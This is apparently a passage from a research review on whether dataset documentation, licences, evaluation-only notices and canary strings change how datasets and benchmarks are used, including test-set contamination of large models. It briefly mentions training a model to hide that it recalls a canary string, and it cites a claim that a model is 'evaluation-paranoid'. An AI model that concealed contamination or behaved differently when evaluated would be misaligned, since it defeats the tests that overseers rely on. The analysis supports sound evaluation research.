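By the end of the interviews, all 12 engineers without a datasheet had named an ethical issue. Most apparently knew about such problems but had not treated them as part of the job. Boyd suggests that organisations could achieve a lot just by asking engineers about ethics, which would take much less work than writing a datasheet. But asking helps only with problems that people can work out for themselves, and nobody could have guessed where the invented benchmark's Spanish-language raters trained.

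### From noticing to deciding

While working, the engineers made too few decisions for Boyd to compare the groups. Four considered replacing the photographs with another dataset, and all four had the datasheet. On its own, that split would be fairly unlikely by chance (p is about 0.04), but Boyd recorded many kinds of decision, and with enough comparisons a split like this will turn up by chance. One engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the project altogether.

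Engineers who noticed a problem often did not act on it. Nine raised privacy or consent concerns about the photographs, but only two people in the whole study considered doing anything about such concerns. Many proposed ways to correct the shortage of women and people with darker skin, but they disagreed about the goal. Some wanted the photographs to match the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from each demographic group, and one wanted them to match the criminal population. Two engineers, one with the datasheet and one without, thought of darkening the skin in existing photographs. The one with the datasheet soon decided that this was probably a bad idea, because facial features differ too.

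The experiment also has limits that more participants would not fix. The task was simulated, had no consequences, and involved training data rather than evaluation data. Boyd transcribed and labelled the sessions alone, and she could see from the screen recordings who had a datasheet. One recording failed, so she relied on handwritten notes for one of the seven engineers who raised an issue unprompted. She writes that engineers with datasheets noticed issues earlier, but she did not compare times because the moment of noticing was too hard to pin down.

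Her datasheet was also unusually candid. Rondina and colleagues found a warning about unsuitable uses for only two of 100 popular datasets, and a reader can't notice a problem that the creators left out. A typical datasheet therefore probably has less effect than hers did.

Papers that cite this work tend to leave out these limits. *Right the Docs* (Reid and Williams, 2023) says in a review of earlier research that the experiment demonstrates the benefit of datasheets, but the experiment is better described as a promising pilot.

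For evaluation data, the evidence consists of individual cases. For example, the auditors of MedCalc-Bench could trace wrong answers to their cause because its makers had published the scoring logic. But the auditors were experts looking for errors, so the case is weak evidence of how documentation affects an ordinary user who skims a dataset card.

### Choosing a different dataset

People who work with data say they want documentation when choosing a dataset. Reid and Williams interviewed 13 people who worked with voice data or similar data, and examined the documents for nine voice datasets. One interviewee needed to know how many men and women spoke in a dataset in order to test a system fairly on both. The interviewee sometimes had to search the recordings for this information, and sometimes could not find it at all.

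The documents also differed in what they covered and how they described it, so readers could not easily compare datasets. This supports the case for standard fields, since a good description of one dataset helps little in choosing among nine. But people say in interviews what they want from documentation, and they may choose differently in practice. For example, a hospital might value a careful datasheet and still pick the benchmark that everyone else uses.

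The closest thing to an experiment on whether documentation affects what people choose to use involved AI models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, added detailed model cards, which are descriptive pages similar to dataset cards, to 42 popular models on Hugging Face. Each model previously had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the new cards, which averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each. The researchers also randomly sampled 92 similar models and left their pages unchanged. For both groups, they compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change.

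| | Models with new cards | Change in their downloads | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch, week of 7 November 2022 | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| Second batch, week of 14 November 2022 | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |

In the first batch, downloads of the comparison models rose by 2.4%, so the new cards made no visible difference. In the second batch, downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

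Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both batches, and a holiday would have reduced downloads of the comparison models too. There were only 16 models, so a few that happened to become popular could also explain the second result. The researchers acknowledge that their sample was small and call for larger randomised studies.

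Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that people had chosen well. Suppose 60 health services in Spain and 40 in Latin America were considering the invented benchmark's Spanish-language questions. Without a datasheet, all 100 might download them. With one, the 40 in Latin America might look elsewhere, and downloads would fall by 40% because the datasheet had worked. A polished page with no warnings could attract more users of every kind, including those who should not use the questions. Download counts also don't show what people do with the files afterwards.

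### Newer experiments and AI agents

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had people choose among datasets with better or worse documentation. The closest is *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025), which studied people analysing Wikipedia data with noise added for privacy. The researchers wrote documentation for the data and used it as a "design probe", a way to learn how people engage with such data. This method can help improve documentation, but it does not measure whether documentation leads to better choices. The experts they consulted disagreed about how much technical detail Wikipedia data users need. Anyone writing a datasheet for both engineers and hospital managers will also have to decide how much to include.

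AI agents can now search for datasets and load them, and Croissant files are meant to be read by software. An agent could read all the RAI fields of 50 datasets in the time a person takes to read one datasheet, so the length that put off three of the engineers would matter less. No published experiment seems to have varied this metadata and recorded which datasets agents chose, so it is unknown whether agents act on it. *Revisiting Task-Oriented Dataset Search in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a benchmark for dataset search and cites Croissant, but finding a dataset that fits a task is a different skill from rejecting one because of its limitations.

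An agent might also rely too heavily on metadata. If the invented team had wrongly recorded that its Spanish-language raters trained in four countries, an agent that accepted every field without checking it would confidently recommend the benchmark to a Mexican hospital.

### What happened to withdrawn face datasets

The best evidence on whether users obey limits on how a dataset may be used comes from facial recognition. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed 946 papers that cited three datasets of faces or people, or datasets and models derived from them. The creators of two of the three, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University's DukeMTMC, withdrew them in April 2019 after critics objected to how the images had been collected and how others were using them.

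| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in papers from 2020, in a 20% sample | 54 | 73 |
| Original data still available | Yes, on two public archives | Not found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| What visitors found at the dataset's own address | Filler text | An error message |

If the sample is representative, papers published in the year after the withdrawal used the two datasets or their derivatives about 600 times. In a blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers counted at least 135 later papers that used the Duke data, many of them at leading conferences. Some of this work must have begun before the withdrawal, since a paper can take a year to appear. Authors who already had results may have been reluctant to discard them.

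This case does not show that researchers ignore documentation, because they had hardly any. Microsoft told a journalist only that it had removed the dataset because "the research challenge is over". One of the Duke creators apologised for breaking the rules of the university's ethics board, but not through an official channel. The licences also disappeared from the datasets' websites. Someone who came across a derived dataset in 2020 may not have known that anything was wrong with the original.

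Peng and colleagues also found that papers rarely lead their readers to a dataset's documentation, so readers may never see a warning on the dataset's original page. Of 60 papers they sampled, only six gave a web address or similar access details for the dataset. They could not tell which dataset 42 of 446 citations referred to.

They recommend that creators state a withdrawal explicitly and try to display the notice wherever copies remain. They also want conferences to require authors to check whether a dataset has been withdrawn. If the invented team withdrew its benchmark, it should remove the questions but leave the datasheet online, with the date and reason for the withdrawal at the top, because deleting the whole page would also delete the warning.

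### Restrictions on commercial use

MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research. Peng and colleagues found 21 public code repositories with models trained on it. Three kept that restriction, and the other 18 offered their models under licences that permit commercial use.

They also looked at 14 online discussions about whether companies may use models trained on non-commercial data. One participant wrote that nearly everyone assumes they may, because the alternative would be "extremely inconvenient". The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that people sometimes know about a restriction and decide that it doesn't apply to them. Better documentation alone would not change that, though more precise terms might. The MS-Celeb-1M licence, for example, did not make clear whether it covered trained models, which a dataset's creator could settle in one sentence.

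Labeled Faces in the Wild is closer to the invented benchmark because its main purpose is testing. Since 2019, its website has carried a disclaimer warning that nobody should use the dataset to conclude that an algorithm is suitable for any commercial purpose. Peng and colleagues nevertheless found four commercial systems that advertised their scores on it. Three of the 38 results added to the website before 2014 were for commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016.

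Part of that increase came before the disclaimer, so it mostly shows why a disclaimer became necessary. When the dataset came out in 2007, no system scored well enough on it for the result to be a selling point. The disclaimer was added 12 years later, when companies already routinely quoted their scores, and it had no legal force. An earlier disclaimer might have worked better, but there is no comparable dataset with an early one to test this.

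The newer licence audits also record labels without measuring behaviour. A 2025 audit by Jewitt and colleagues found that 35.5% of steps from a model to an application removed restrictive clauses. In 2026, Jewitt and colleagues traced the use of StarCoder, a code-writing model with the kind of licence that prohibits certain uses, such as surveillance or medical decisions. Of 321 applications that used the model and declared a licence, 314 had dropped the model's licence terms. Those 314 may all have followed the restrictions on use, since a coding assistant can lose its licence text without being used for surveillance. But anyone who builds on one of them will not learn from its licence that the restrictions exist.

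### Evaluation-only notices and canary strings

There appears to be no study of whether developers follow a notice that a dataset is for evaluation only. Outsiders usually can't check, because most developers of leading models do not publish their training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) argues that anyone who publishes scores on a public test should either release the training data or report how much of the test it contains. Few of the scores users see come with either the data or an overlap figure.

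Models are sometimes trained on evaluation data by accident, as a German and English model was on GPQA. The model's developers could have kept this quiet, so disclosed cases are probably a small part of the total.

There is more evidence about canary strings, because anyone can ask a model to repeat one. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had all learned BIG-bench's string, as had two leading models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 could produce it reliably. By then, the string had been in use for more than three years, and at least three large companies had trained on text that contained it. Developers have since replaced these models.

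That does not prove that they trained on the test questions, because a model could also have learned the string from blog posts and discussions about AI evaluation. Google's Dave Orr has confirmed that the company does not filter for the string. *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* explains that Google instead searches its training data for the contents of the tests. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this as the stronger method because it also catches copies of a question with the string removed.

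The commenter's point is reasonable for well-known tests. But a developer can search for a test's questions only if it knows about the test and has a copy, whereas it can filter for a shared canary string without either. The invented team could not assume its test would be on Google's list. Searching for exact text may also miss reworded questions, a problem that *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines. Both the commenter and the critics of Google's approach favour using both filters, which would take little extra work.

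According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, Anthropic's public statements strongly imply that it filters for canary strings. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce BIG-bench's canary string. The filter may have missed some copies, such as those with altered spacing, but this is a guess.

The evidence is stronger for an older model. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) cites a test of 19 BIG-bench tasks in which the base version of GPT-4 recalled large portions of the code for several, including one on simple arithmetic. Since OpenAI did not use BIG-bench to evaluate GPT-4, the contamination was more likely an accident than an attempt to raise scores.

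A model that can't repeat the canary string may still have been trained on the test questions, because a developer could delete the string and keep the questions, or train the model not to repeat it. Canary strings are therefore better at detecting careless training on test data than at confirming that a developer avoided it.

Even occasional failures matter because a little exposure is enough to distort a score. In a controlled experiment, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* estimated the lowest error that models could reach on a mathematics test they had not seen, however much computing power was used to train them. Almost all the models whose training data included copies of the test had lower error than that limit.

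This evidence doesn't show whether canary strings reduce contamination. They don't eliminate it, but models might have seen even more of BIG-bench without one. Finding out would require comparing marked questions with similar unmarked ones, which nobody seems to have done.

### Building better datasets

Gebru and colleagues hoped that answering a datasheet's questions would lead creators to make better datasets. No study appears to have compared datasets made with and without those questions.

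The interviews by Heger and colleagues are the closest evidence on whether documentation changes how datasets are used. Practitioners had trouble connecting the documentation questions with possible harms, which is a reason to doubt that it does, but the researchers did not examine whether anyone then changed a dataset.

Comparing existing datasets with and without datasheets would be misleading. Gebru and colleagues point out that a datasheet lets creators stand out as caring about transparency. Careful creators are therefore more likely to write one, and their datasets would probably be better even without it.

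Conference requirements are also badly timed for improving data, because many authors will first read the eight RAI fields shortly before the deadline, when the data is complete. If the requirement does improve data, the improvement should appear in an author's next dataset. The earliest evidence would be in the 2027 submissions of people who also submitted in 2026.

### A trial that would answer the question

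A useful trial would measure whether people make better decisions, which means agreeing in advance on what a good decision is. The participants should be people who choose benchmarks at work, such as developers of medical chatbots and hospital staff who buy them. Each would advise several fictional clinics on which of six medical benchmarks to rely on, if any. The trial would assign participants at random to three groups:

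- The first sees an ordinary dataset page with a description and sample questions.
- The second also gets a full datasheet and the RAI fields.
- The third gets the ordinary page and one question: "What could make these scores misleading for this clinic?"

The third group is there because nearly all of Boyd's engineers could name an issue once she asked. If the question alone worked as well as the datasheet, creators could write much less.

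Suppose one of the six is the invented benchmark. Before the trial, independent clinicians would decide that it suits a clinic in Madrid but not one in Mexico City, unless someone there first checks the answers. A good datasheet should lead more people to choose it for Madrid and fewer for Mexico City. If it only made readers nervous, they would reject the benchmark for both clinics. That difference would show up in the trial but not in download figures, because half of the nervous readers' decisions would count as wrong.

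Participants would then use their chosen benchmark to compare two chatbots and write a short recommendation. The recommendation would show whether they followed the benchmark's stated limits, for example by reporting a separate score for each language. Two people who did not know which group each participant was in would grade each recommendation, and the researchers would publish their analysis plan before starting.

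The trial would have to be much larger than the first experiment. If datasheets raised the share of people who notice a problem from 33% to 64%, about 85 participants in two equal groups would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a more realistic improvement, from 40% to 50% good decisions, would require about 390 people in each group, or almost 1,200 across three groups. Having each person advise several clinics would reduce that number somewhat.

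The same task would be cheap to run with AI agents. Researchers could give an agent the same six benchmarks hundreds of times and change one fact in the metadata, such as replacing "trained in Spain" with "trained in Mexico". If the recommendation for Mexico City stayed the same, the agent was not using the field. They could also move the fact from the biases field to the limitations field to see whether its position matters.

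People in a trial know they are being watched and have time set aside to read, so a field trial should follow. Hugging Face could choose 400 evaluation datasets with thin documentation, publish full cards for a random half, and publish cards for the rest two years later. Writing the first 200 cards would take about 130 hours at 40 minutes each, the time model cards took, though dataset cards might take longer. Graders would then read papers that used the datasets, without being told which datasets had published cards, and record whether each use stayed within the limits stated on the dataset's card. For datasets still waiting, graders would use a card that had been written but not yet published.

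Testing whether documentation deters training on test data needs a separate experiment. A team could write 2,000 new questions and divide them at random into four sets of 500, which would make the sets about equally difficult. It would keep one set private and publish the other three on separate sites: one with no notice, one with an evaluation-only notice, and one with both the notice and a canary string. A year later, the team would test new models on all four sets. If the models did better on the unmarked set than on the private one, but no better on the marked sets than on the private one, the markings would have worked.

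With 500 questions per set and models that get about 80% right, this test could reliably detect only gaps of about seven percentage points or more, so it would miss slight contamination. The team should also decide beforehand what counts as reproducing the string. To score near copies, *AgentFairBench* counts the single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the string, divides by the length of the longer of the two, and subtracts the result from one. A 28-character string with one wrong character scores about 0.96.

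A funder could run the trial on dataset creators by giving half of its new dataset projects the datasheet questions before they collect any data and the other half the same questions just before release. Every team would end up with a datasheet, so any difference in the data would come from the timing. Experts who hadn't seen the datasheets would check a sample of each dataset's labels for errors and note which groups were missing. The trial would take several years because the teams would first have to build their datasets.
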